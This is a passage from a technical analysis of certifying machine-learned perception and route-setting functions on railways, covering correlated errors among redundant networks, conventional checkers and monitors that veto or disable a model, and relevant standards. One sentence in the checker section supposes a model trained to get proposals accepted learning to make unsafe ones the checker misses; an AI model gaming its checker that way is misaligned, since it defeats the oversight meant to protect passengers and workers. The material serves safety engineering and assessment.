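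This is about 300 times better than the target of 10^-7. The published calculation wrongly gives about 6 × 10^-5 failures per hour for one module, while its own inputs give 0.0016 × 2/24 = 1.3 × 10^-4. The final result does not use the incorrect figure. The paper also gives a range of 0.0016 to 0.005 for the module's miss probability when the channels miss between 2% and 10%, although multiplying the channels' miss probabilities would give 0.0004 to 0.01.

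A later technical report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), keeps the design and the target, and uses a miss probability of 5% for the network. Railway experts had judged such input values plausible, which is weaker support than a measurement. But the exact value hardly matters if the channels are independent, because even if each missed one obstacle in ten, the six together would have 8.3 × 10^-8 misses per hour and still meet the target.

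### How many misses may the modules share?

The result is much more sensitive to misses that the modules share. Let q be the probability that a module misses an obstacle, and let c be the share of these misses that all three modules have in common. With d encounters per hour, the hazard rate is approximately:

λ ≈ d × (c × q + q^3)

| Share of module misses common to all three | Hazard rate per hour |
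|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10^-10 |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10^-8 |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10^-6 |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10^-5 |
| 100% | 1.3 × 10^-4 |

If 1% of the misses are common, the rate is 13 times the target. To meet the target, fewer than about 0.075% of the misses, or one in 1,300, can be common. With better channels that each missed 1% of obstacles instead of 4%, up to 1.2% of the module misses could be common.

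### Hard obstacles are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee showed in a 1985 model of software written in several versions why programs from separate teams tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so many development teams will get them wrong. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x. If two teams work independently, the probability that both versions fail is:

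P(both fail) = (average of θ)^2 + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

Suppose one obstacle in ten is hard to see, perhaps because it is half hidden or nearly the same colour as the ballast. Each channel misses 31% of these obstacles and 1% of the others, which averages to the 4% that Gleirscher and colleagues used. Within each group, the channels miss obstacles independently. Two channels then both miss 0.97% of obstacles, six times the 0.16% found by multiplying their average miss rates. All six channels miss the same obstacle in about 0.009% of cases, which gives 7.4 × 10^-6 misses per hour, or 74 times the target.

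Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions developed by different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if both methods have trouble with the same inputs. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent versions. This is a good reason to pair a network with a conventional program, as Gleirscher and colleagues do. But both of their programs use camera images, and an image of a brown trunk in poor light gives either program little information.

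### Measured correlations between networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often separately trained networks fail together, in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They trained pairs of simple networks to recognise handwritten letters or small colour photographs, and calculated the correlation between the two networks' errors. A correlation of 0 means the networks fail independently, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

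| What differed between the two networks | Correlation for letters | Correlation for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither data, structure nor method of choosing starting values | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Only the structure | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Only the training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Separate training data helped more than anything else, but even then the errors were far from independent.

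If two networks each miss an obstacle with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p^2 + ρ × p × (1 − p). For p = 4% and correlations between 0.58 and 0.74, a module of two such networks would miss 2.4% to 3.0% of obstacles, compared with 4% for a single network. Even if the three modules were independent, the hazard rate would be 11 to 23 times the target, and meeting the target would require a correlation below about 0.23 within each module.

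These correlations may not apply to the freight train. The test images were tiny, and the networks got between 9% and 34% of them wrong. A conventional program might also share fewer errors with a network than a second network would, but Gleirscher and colleagues do not report measuring this.

Developers can train networks to avoid each other's errors. When Gottschalk and colleagues penalised shared errors during training, the correlation for letters eventually fell below 0.3. But the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%, because the training in effect rewarded them for making different errors instead of fewer. A milder penalty worked better, reducing the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

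More recent work on larger models also gives little reason to expect their errors to be independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found only positive correlations between the errors of the models it compared. It also describes how errors in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, carry over to models that developers adapt from it. Two suppliers who start from the same foundation model could therefore deliver networks that make some of the same errors.

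*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers text instead of images and includes up to 349 models in one comparison. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same developer or had the same basic structure. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If this holds for obstacle detectors, a growing share of their remaining misses will be common to all of them as the networks improve. A supplier who measured the correlation on early versions would then underestimate it for later ones.

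Running one model several times helps even less. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six vision-language models each traced paths through the same pictures three times. Agreement between a model's runs on which pictures it got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs of a model both failed, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time.

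On the same scale, image classifiers agreed with people at only 0.15 to 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025). A person watching the camera images from a control room might therefore catch some of the network's misses, but a railway that buys driverless trains usually doesn't want to pay someone to watch each train.

### What radar and lidar can add

Adding a different kind of sensor can reduce the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula. Radar works without daylight, and its radio waves pass through fog. Lidar measures distances with its own laser light, so it also works at night, although fog scatters the light. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding both to their design to reduce the hazard rate further.

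Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.25, compared with about 0.67 for five networks that all saw the same images of letters. They warn that the results of this toy experiment don't directly apply to real cameras, radar and lidar, which differ much more than five viewing angles do.

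Whether the freight train meets the target depends on how well the radar detects the obstacles that the cameras miss. In the example with hard obstacles, all six camera channels miss an obstacle 7.4 × 10^-6 times per hour. To meet the target of 10^-7 per hour, the radar may miss no more than 1.4% of those obstacles. If it misses 4%, the rate is 3 × 10^-7 per hour, three times the target.

A supplier can't take this figure from the radar's average performance. The radar may detect nearly all the obstacles the cameras miss if those are cars in fog, but it may miss most of them if they are thin branches, which reflect radio waves much less strongly than metal does. The supplier therefore has to find enough obstacles that are hard for cameras to detect and concentrate the test on them.

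### Can a test on pixels prove independence?

Gleirscher and colleagues do not simply assume that the two channels of a module are independent. They propose a statistical test based on which parts of an image each channel uses:

1. Both channels process the same series of test images.
2. For each image and channel, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential for the result. It marks them with ones in a grid of zeros.
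3. A chi-squared test, a standard check for a statistical connection, compares the two series of grids.
4. If the grids are connected, the developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. If not, the developers conclude that the two channels miss obstacles independently.

The conclusion does not follow, because the marked pixels alone do not determine whether a channel misses the obstacle. The same pixels can show a clear trunk in one photograph and grey mist in another. The network might rely on the trunk and the conventional program on the branches, so their grids would have little in common, but fog would hide both parts of the tree.

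The test can also reject a good pair of channels. Two competent detectors should both use the pixels that show the tree, so both grids will have ones where the tree is. With enough images, the test should detect this connection, even if the channels' rare misses are independent.

The proposed test has practical problems too. A chi-squared test sorts results into categories and needs several results in each, but a grid of one million pixels has 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and Gleirscher and colleagues do not explain how to group them. If the developers keep retraining and testing until a pair passes, a pair with a weak connection may pass by luck. The test also compares only the two channels inside a module. Independence between the three modules relies on different training and different image recognition software, although a common share of just 0.075% between them uses up the whole target.

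Comparing the misses themselves is more direct. Gottschalk and colleagues used a chi-squared test on their networks' errors and rejected independence for every combination of data, structure and starting values. A supplier could run the same test on 10,000 recorded encounters. At a 4% miss rate, each channel would miss about 400 obstacles, and two independent channels would both miss about 16. With a correlation of 0.58, they would both miss about 240. A test of this size could easily show whether the correlation within a module is below 0.23.

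A test on 10,000 obstacles could not show that the modules share few enough misses. A module that misses 0.16% of obstacles would miss about 16 in that test. If all three modules shared 1% of those misses, the expected number of shared misses would be 0.16, so the supplier would probably see none even though the system was 13 times worse than the target.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that this problem is general. To demonstrate at 95% confidence that a correlation is below a small value r, a supplier needs about 2.7/r^2 samples, even if the true correlation is zero. In the simple model behind the table of common shares, a share of 0.075% corresponds to a correlation between modules of about 0.00075, so the supplier would need about 4.8 million encounters, compared with 2.5 million to test the complete system directly. Redundancy can make the train much safer, but the supplier still needs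 the long test unless someone can justify independence in another way.

### Redundancy and the railway standard

Gleirscher and colleagues concede that EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore argue that the railway standards are not enough to certify the obstacle detector. They turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that takes into account systematic failures that remain because of imperfect training. UL 4600 sets no failure rates for the SILs.

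They nevertheless use a rule from EN 50129 to exempt the design from having to detect simultaneous faults in all three modules, on the grounds that each module fails less than 2 × 10^-4 times per hour. But almost all the module failures in their calculation are missed obstacles. They concede that the standard's redundancy rules cover only random hardware faults. If so, the exemption can't cover three networks that miss the same obstacle.

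### The cost in false alarms

If any of six channels can stop the train, a false alarm from any one of them will stop it too. Suppose each channel wrongly reports an obstacle once every 100 hours. A train with one channel would then make 40 unnecessary stops in a year of 4,000 hours. With six channels whose false alarms are independent, it would make about 240, or one every 17 hours.

Independence between channels helps with missed obstacles but leads to more false alarms, because the channels rarely make the same mistake at the same time. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment with viewing angles, at least one of the five networks recognised 97% of the digits, but all five recognised only 39%. A voter that stops the train at any disagreement would have stopped it for more than half of the digits.

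Peleska and colleagues treat false alarms as an availability problem, not a safety problem. But *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for such systems. An unnecessary stop can be dangerous, for example when a wagon is burning in a tunnel.

The designers could require two or three channels to report an obstacle before the train brakes. The table shows how this affects missed obstacles, first if the channels are independent and then if one obstacle in ten is hard to see.

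| Channels that must report an obstacle | Misses per hour, independent channels | Misses per hour, with hard obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 3.4 × 10^-10 | 7.4 × 10^-6 |
| 2 of 6 | 5.0 × 10^-8 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| 3 of 6 | 3.0 × 10^-6 | 6.6 × 10^-4 |

With independent channels, a system that requires two reports still meets the target, and if each false alarm lasts one second, two would coincide only about once in 1.2 million hours. With hard obstacles, the same rule gives over 1,000 times the permitted rate of misses. False alarms can also have a common cause, such as a shadow across the rails that looks like a branch to several channels at once, so requiring two reports would prevent fewer of them than expected.

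A compromise is to slow the train gently after one report and apply the emergency brake when a second channel confirms it. If confirmation takes a second, a train at 120 km/h uses up to 33 of the 300 metres between the point where the tree first becomes recognisable and the point where the train must brake.

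## Can a conventional checker carry the target instead?

A learned model may not have to meet the target itself if another program, the checker, can block its unsafe outputs. The model proposes an action, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Engineers write, analyse and test the checker by conventional methods. It only has to recognise unsafe proposals, whereas every channel in the voting design of Gleirscher and colleagues has to do all of the obstacle detection.

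If every proposal must pass through the checker, the TFFR and the SIL apply to the checker. The supplier can then calculate a failure rate for the checker's hardware and write its software under the existing rules, without explaining how the model works.

### How often does an unsafe proposal get through?

The hazard rate depends on both parts:

λ = u × q

Here u is the number of unsafe proposals per hour, and q is the probability that the checker passes one. The table uses invented values.

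| Unsafe proposals by the model | Hazards per hour if the checker passes 1 in 10,000 | Hazards per hour if it passes 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |
| One in 10 hours | 10^-5 | 10^-7 |
| Ten an hour | 10^-3 | 10^-5 |

A checker that passes one in 10,000 unsafe proposals meets a target of 10^-7 per hour if the model makes one unsafe proposal every 1,000 hours. If the model makes ten an hour, the same checker passes one about every six weeks.

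The supplier therefore still has to test the model, but for 3,000 hours instead of 30 million. If the model makes no unsafe proposals in that time, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that it makes at most one per 1,000 hours. The supplier also has to show that the checker rejects 30,000 unsafe proposals in a row, and these have to resemble the ones the model will make in service.

The checker can pass an unsafe proposal because its hardware has failed or because its rules have a gap. If the hardware fails dangerously 10^-9 times per hour and each failure ends in a safe state no later than the first accident, the hazard rate from hardware failures cannot exceed 10^-9 per hour, however bad the model is. The hazard rate from a gap in the rules has no such limit, because the checker will pass every unsafe proposal that fits the gap. If developers train the model to get as many proposals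 accepted as possible, it might learn to make the unsafe ones that the checker misses.

### Route requests

In Gabler and Hiremath's route-setting example, a SIL 4 interlocking rejects the AI's unsafe requests. They worry that software that keeps sending unsafe requests will eventually get one accepted by pure probability. This is possible if the interlocking's hardware fails. But an intact interlocking responds the same way to the same request in the same situation, so varying the requests is more likely to expose a gap in its rules than repeating one request.

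They suggest two alternatives to setting a numerical limit for the AI. In one, all the AI's requests first go through a second interlocking, developed to SIL 2 with different logic from the main SIL 4 interlocking. If the second interlocking stops 99% of unsafe requests, only 1% reach the main one. The benefit is smaller if both use the same faulty description of the track layout.

The other option is a SIL 2 monitor that counts how often the interlocking rejects a request and disables the AI after more than one rejection in 24 hours. The monitor limits u instead of reducing q. A model that made an unsafe request every hour would be disabled within a few hours, while a model that made one per 1,000 hours would trip the monitor by chance about once in five years. The monitor can't count the requests that matter most, those the interlocking wrongly accepts.

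Gabler and Hiremath would treat the AI as a non-safety system with either addition. Suppliers have built second interlockings for conventional route-setting software, but Gabler and Hiremath say the industry has avoided both additions because of their complications.

### Speed limits and doors

In automatic train operation, software drives the train while a separate train protection system applies the brakes if the train goes too fast or too far. The table gives some of the targets that Foreste and colleagues left to the on-board software after allowing for such barriers. They don't assume that any function is a learned model, but responsibility would be divided the same way if one were.

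| Function | Final TFFR per hour |
|---|---|
| Determine the maximum authorised speed | None ("no impact") |
| Stop exactly at the intended location | Above 10^-4 |
| Compute the operational speed and acceleration | 10^-6 |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10^-7 |
| Start opening the doors | 10^-9 |
| Match the stored map data to the route | 10^-9 |

The function that determines the maximum speed needs no target, because train protection fully controls speeding, provided that staff and other systems have given it correct data. The existing barrier for the doors only keeps them shut while the train is moving, so the train could still open them where there is no platform. Foreste and colleagues propose that train protection should also check whether the train is aligned with the platform, but this barrier does not exist yet.

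Foreste and colleagues could not confirm the designers' assumption that the whole driving module would need only basic integrity. They suggest adding independent barriers, or having another module with its own safety requirements supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs. The second suggestion is a checker inside the automatic driver. All the relaxed targets also depend on the assumption that the barriers are fully independent of the functions whose failures they protect against.

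### What makes a proposal checkable?

Checking whether two routes conflict is much easier than planning routes for a hundred delayed trains. The interlocking gets the train positions and point settings from trackside equipment, so it does not have to rely on the software that requested the route. Train protection likewise only has to compare a measured speed with a permitted one. The design works when a checker much simpler than the program needed for the original task can test the safety property using trustworthy information.

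Track detection only partly meets this condition. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes a study for the International Union of Railways in which a model examines camera images and proposes, for example, that a track is free. An independent controller then checks the proposal against rules for the path's geometry, the distance between the rails, and the rails' parallelism and curvature. The French company built a proof of concept with U-Net, a type of network that labels each pixel of an image. It considers the approach reliable, but its announcement gives no error rates.

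These rules are good at catching impossible output, since two lines that cross or drift apart cannot be a railway track. But the neighbouring track has the same gauge and would also pass. A correctly detected pair of rails can have a person standing between them. If a tree hides a few metres of rail and the model fills in the missing part, the geometry still passes. The checks that CLEARSY lists are therefore much better evidence that the model has found a track than that the track is free.

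### Why is "no obstacle ahead" hard to check?

If the freight train's network detects a tree, a checker can examine the location the network gives. If the network detects nothing, the checker has to search the whole track for anything the network might have missed. To do that, the simple program has to become a second obstacle detector.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the main difficulty for self-driving cars. It argues that a checker with its own perception can't be simple enough to verify while also preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions and intervening only when necessary. Suppose the checker brakes when at least 10% of its lidar points are too close. It will miss a motorcycle that covers only 5% of the view, but with a lower threshold it might brake for falling snow. Software that can distinguish snow from a motorcycle is much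 harder to verify.

Their solution, certified control, makes the main system provide the evidence. The main system sends the checker a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings digitally, so the main system can leave readings out but cannot invent them.

For a clear road, the certificate contains lidar points. Each reflection is evidence of an unobstructed line between the sensor and the point where the light bounced back. The checker tests whether:

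- every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance;
- the points reach the edges of the lane;
- the gaps between points are small enough.

If all of this is true, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. The main system can use any method to remove snowflakes, because if it also removes a real obstacle, it leaves a gap that the checker will detect.

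Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The checker accepted certificates for a clear path through the confetti. When the team altered the main software to ignore plastic cables representing fallen branches, the checker rejected the certificate. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 in the main software, and the team proved the checker's code correct by hand.

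The proof covers only what the certificate can express. A tall, thin object can fit between the points, and a paper bag leaves the same gap as a rock. Both the range and the gaps are harder problems for the freight train. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are 1.2 metres apart at 700 metres, so a person could stand between them. Many beams on an open line would also hit nothing within range, and a beam that does not return gives the checker no evidence that the track is clear.

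### A checker that sets the speed limit

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) accept that the checker has to perceive, but they simplify its task by not requiring it to identify objects, because a car has to avoid anything solid in its path. In one of the fatal crashes they reviewed, the car's software repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian and then ignored her.

The checker uses a conventional lidar algorithm that groups points by their geometry. Bansal and colleagues analysed the conditions under which it always detects an obstacle. They illustrate this kind of limit with a simple formula:

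y ≥ a × x + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the checker has found and a collision is possible, the checker makes the car brake.

A limit of this kind also gives a maximum safe speed. Suppose a = 0.002 and b = 0.15 metres on the freight train. The checker is then sure to detect an obstacle half a metre high at up to 175 metres. The train needs 700 metres to stop from 120 km/h, and stopping distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it could stop within 175 metres from about 60 km/h. At 120 km/h, the checker would be sure to detect in time only obstacles at least 1.55 metres high, which excludes most fallen trees and many children.

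The railway could therefore assign the whole target to the checker at 60 km/h and use the network only to make the ride smoother. At 120 km/h, the network would again have to detect anything the checker might miss.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on real sensor data and the whole design in simulation, where they deliberately made the neural network miss obstacles. A successor, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), lets the network and the checker cooperate more closely but keeps the speed limit. Its guarantee also assumes that no sensor fails, so the lidar's failure rate would have to come from a separate analysis.

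### Certified control for railway signs

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, applied the idea to three shunting signs, one of which means "stop". All three show two similar shapes, and only the angle differs. The network sends the checker the image, the type of sign and its position, and a conventional program tests whether the shapes have the right size and angle. They tried three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images with 43,638 signs:

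| Network | False detections without checker | False detections with checker | Correct detections without checker | Correct detections with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Middle | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Largest | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

Overall, the checker passed five of 14,086 false detections, or about one in 2,800. If every false detection were dangerous, a network with this checker would meet a target of 10^-7 per hour only if the network made no more than one false detection in about 3,500 hours. The estimate is rough, because Roßbach and Leuschel made the images by altering a few photographs of signs and pasting them onto other pictures. They had also not yet verified the checker.

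The checker also rejected 10% to 15% of the correct detections. It can't recover signs that the networks never report, and the networks missed about 40% to 50% of the signs before any checking.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) put a network and the checker into a simulated train and found that wrong rejections were dangerous. The train drove through a shunting yard 500 times in each arrangement. Some arrangements included a map of the signals, so the train would stop if the network reported no signal where the map showed one.

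| Arrangement | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled, in model units |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 6.4 |
| Network and checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Network and map | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Network, map and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Network, map and checker, but stop signals skip the checker | 80.4% | 247.0 |

The network alone was perfectly safe because it kept reporting stop signals that did not exist, so the train hardly moved. The checker removed every false detection but also rejected some real stop signals. The map did not always help, because a signal could change to "stop" after the network had recognised it as "proceed". If the checker then rejected the new detection, the train could run past the signal.

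Letting stop signals bypass the checker returned safety to about the level without a checker. The difference between 80.4% and 82.8% could easily be chance. A checker should therefore be able to veto a proposal to go but not a proposal to stop. The map is useful because the train can use it to check for missed signals, but it can't predict obstacles such as fallen trees.

### Shared sensors and unsafe stops

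A checker can also fail at the same time as the model. Roßbach and Leuschel's checker examines the same image as the network, so if the camera repeats an old image of a "proceed" sign, both will accept it. The digital signature in certified control shows that a reading came from the sensor, not that the lens was clean. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that shared failures of sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the planned fallback. A separate lidar would help on the freight train, but not against a delay in a computer that processes both the camera images and the lidar points.

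If the train stops whenever the checker rejects a proposal, a checker that examines ten certificates a second and wrongly rejects one in a million will stop it about every 28 hours. Gabler and Hiremath point out that a heavy freight train may be unable to restart on a long, steep gradient. Foreste and colleagues found a similar problem with the passenger alarm, which makes the train brake if the driver does not respond within ten seconds. On a driverless train, the control centre might not receive the alarm, and the train could then stop in a tunnel or with a fire on board.

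*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a road vehicle that can switch to a simpler, rule-based detector if its monitors find that the AI's view of the surroundings is inconsistent. The vehicle can then keep driving, but only as safely as that detector allows.

Handing control to a person also has risks. Gabler and Hiremath note that disabling the AI route setter moves the risk back to the human controllers, which may not be the safest result. Jackson and colleagues write that people become less attentive when they supervise automation for a long time. When the monitor switches off the AI after two rejections, it could therefore leave a busy junction to a controller who has not set a route by hand for months.

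## What do standards and railway authorities accept?

An independent assessor has to judge the supplier's evidence, and a safety authority has to authorise the freight train, before it can run with its neural network, with or without a checker. Assessors normally compare the evidence with published standards. The railway standards set failure rates for functions, but they give no separate rate for learned models and no agreed way to show that a model meets the function's rate.

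### "Artificial intelligence" in IEC 61508

The software part of IEC 61508, in its 2010 edition, rates "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended for software architecture at SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer can still use the technique but has to justify it to the assessor.

The entry concerns a narrow kind of AI. According to another part of the standard, AI-based systems can predict and correct faults and support maintenance and supervision. An example would be a program that detects a failing processor on the train and automatically determines how to redistribute its work among the others. The next entry in the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same rating. Braband and Schäbe argue that both uses are reactions to a fault in the control system and would make that system unpredictable. The freight train's network performs the safety function itself and does not repair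 anything, so by their reading the entry does not cover it.

The wording supports them, but their argument removes only one obstacle. IEC 61508 still requires a predictable system, in which development measures have made systematic failures negligible. Braband and Schäbe reply that a learned model can be statistically predictable, because engineers can forecast how often it will be wrong, even without knowing when. This changes the requirement considerably, since a measured error rate may still be far from negligible.

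The third edition could settle the matter, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues still cite the 2010 edition in their 2026 paper.

### The railway software standard

EN 50716 has a much broader entry. Its binding table of software architecture techniques lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" without mentioning fault correction, so Braband and Schäbe's argument does not apply to it. The project page of the British standards body BSI shows a dash for this entry at basic integrity, which means no recommendation for or against. *AI in Railway Software*, a white paper from the software company Critical Software, says the table prohibits AI and machine learning in the architecture at any SIL. "Prohibits" may be too strong, because the lowest rating in such tables is usually "not recommended", which allows justified exceptions.

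The dividing line is therefore a TFFR of 10^-5 per hour. A supplier can use a learned model for a less demanding function without justifying the choice against this table. The target for the freight train's obstacle detection is 100 times stricter, so its supplier would have to justify to the assessor the use of any network.

CENELEC's EN 50716 is replacing the older software standards, EN 50128 and EN 50657. In Slovakia, for example, the older standards cease to be valid on 30 October 2026.

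In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 about AI, with comments due by 26 June and publication planned for April 2027. It adds guidance but no new technical requirements, so it does not set an acceptable miss rate for the freight train. The committee thought that standards for checking AI in safety-critical uses were too immature to justify less restrictive rules.

The table applies to AI software that performs functions while the train runs, and not directly to support tools or the production of source code. A developer could therefore use a language model to draft test cases for a SIL 2 function, subject to the rules for tools. If the vendor keeps changing the model, the developer should record the version and might have to keep a local copy, so that others can reproduce the result years later.

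Learned functions are also difficult to assess, according to the draft. In conventional development, engineers break the system's requirements down into software components and check each step. They cannot do this for a learned model, whose training data probably do not represent every possible input. If the function needs a SIL, developers must follow the standard when writing the software for both the model and the training algorithm. Even if both programs were free of faults, the trained network on the freight train could still miss a brown trunk.

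Code coverage requirements do not close this gap. Standards such as EN 50716 normally require developers to show that their tests have exercised the source code, but Thomas and Conrad point out that a neural network's code has very few branches, so a single random image can exercise most of it.

### Other standards

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469, is a technical report that discusses how far IEC 61508 applies to AI in safety functions. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, it divides building an AI system into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it and generating outputs. The report recommends architectural safeguards, robust training methods and monitoring in service. ISO and IEC are developing a more detailed successor, TS 22440.

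Thomas and Conrad explain that ISO/PAS 8800 extends the existing car standards to cover output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. A railway supplier can use its methods but cannot claim compliance with a railway standard by following it.

CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of EN 50129, keeps the link between TFFRs and SILs. The 2024 draft added requirements on reused systems, tools, cybersecurity and basic integrity, but it has no annex on AI and refers developers to EN 50716 for software.

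| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it offers for learned models |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Third edition in preparation | Target rates for functions, but no process for learned models |
| EN 50716:2023 | Current, amendment in draft | A process for the surrounding software, but no target rate |
| EN 50129:2026 | Approved in March 2026 | Target rates for functions, but no process for learned models |
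| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Published as guidance | Guidance on process, but no target rate |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Nothing final yet |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published for road vehicles | A process for AI in cars |

### The French authority's conditions

The French railway safety authority, the Établissement public de sécurité ferroviaire (EPSF), set out its own position in October 2023. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) is a discussion paper and has no legal force. Its staff state that they have no expertise in machine learning and want to start a debate with people who do. They would authorise a system with a learned model only if it meets four requirements:

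- The supplier must determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a stated scope of use, such as a range of speeds, light and weather.
- Somebody must monitor whether this accuracy lasts.
- After an incident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the model did.
- The people who use the outputs or investigate accidents must have the skills and tools to question them.

EPSF illustrates the first requirement with an obstacle detector that has six outputs: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes for a human, animal, tree or rock. For smoke, it speeds up to the permitted maximum, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stationary train. Mistaking a tree for a rock does no harm, since the train brakes either way. But if the detector mistakes a track worker for smoke, the train accelerates towards the worker. A single accuracy figure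 for all six outputs would not distinguish these errors, so EPSF looks only at the accuracy of "no obstacle" and "smoke".

EPSF wants a maximum probability for every wrong output that could lead to a hazard, which the supplier must include in the safety demonstration for the whole train. The network's misses on intact hardware therefore count towards the hazard rate. This is stricter than the rule for the European design targets, under which a supplier demonstrates the rate for random failures only.

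EPSF cites the European design targets, but it also cites a provision that allows a weaker target if the applicant shows that the weaker target maintains the country's existing level of safety. A supplier could use this provision to argue for a target based on human drivers.

Such a target would depend heavily on how one measures driver performance. Thomas and Conrad report that simple approaches assume one human error per 1,000 hours, which leads to comparatively demanding targets for a detector. They also cite an accident study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions, even in good visibility. Many obstacles appear too late for any train to stop, so this figure does not mean that drivers overlook 70% of obstacles, and it would not justify permitting a detector to miss 70% of them.

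*Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (2024), by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, considers a formal proof of accuracy difficult with current methods and assumes that the demonstration will be partly statistical. It leaves open how many tests are enough. For the freight train's target, the standard formula gives 30 million hours without a miss. The paper also leaves open whether the training data represent everything the train will meet, which is harder to establish because there is no formula for it.

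EPSF expects the supplier to stop the network's learning before it enters service and to record its inputs in a crash-proof "black box", so that investigators could reproduce an incident by feeding the same images to the same version of the network. They would also have to find out quickly whether the network caused the incident, because the authority might need to take every train with that network out of service.

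EPSF also expects investigators to be able to explain individual results, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Some tools highlight the pixels that influenced a network's answer, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that explanations made after training are only a representation of the model's reasoning. They consider an explanation trustworthy only if the model is simple enough to understand directly, like a small decision tree, and nobody has an obstacle detector that simple for photographs of forest lines.

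EPSF authorises a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation, so a supplier cannot obtain a separate approval for the network and would have to show each time how the train uses the network's outputs. The same network could be acceptable on a slow train with a lidar checker but not on a fast train without one.

### Structured safety arguments

Suppliers can construct their own argument where no standard describes acceptable evidence. A safety case is a document demonstrating that a product meets its safety requirements. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), dividing a main claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence, such as a test report.

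ANSI/UL 4600, the standard that Gleirscher and colleagues chose for their obstacle detector, requires a safety case. Braband and Schäbe, who studied the 2019 draft, note that it lists what developers have to argue but not how. It therefore suits the driverless freight train better than a standard written for hand-coded software. It aims for a repeatable assessment of how thorough the case is, but according to its preface, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. An assessor could confirm that the supplier has addressed every topic and still not know whether the network misses one obstacle in 1,000 or one in 100.

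The safe.trAIn project based its argument for a driverless regional train on five kinds of support, which Thomas and Conrad list as development processes adapted to perception, unconventional forms of redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. The team also kept a list of known AI problems, such as wrong labels in the data, and used it to derive requirements and measurements.

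*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on the project by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, says there were no standards for developing AI-based perception and no rules for assessing it. The project aimed to show how a safety case could work rather than to complete one, with most of the testing in simulation because test runs on a busy railway are difficult to arrange. Experts assessed the concept, which is a much weaker endorsement than the authorisation of a train.

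*Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) applies the same notation to a robot that drives under the high-speed trains of the German operator DB Fernverkehr and photographs them. A learned model would search the images for defects such as torn cables. Walter and Hegemann found no code of practice covering the whole problem and no comparable system with a long record, so they had to estimate the risk explicitly. They drew one argument tree for each group of AI-related hazards, on subjects such as image quality, labelling and monitoring. The vendor must provide the evidence at the end of every branch.

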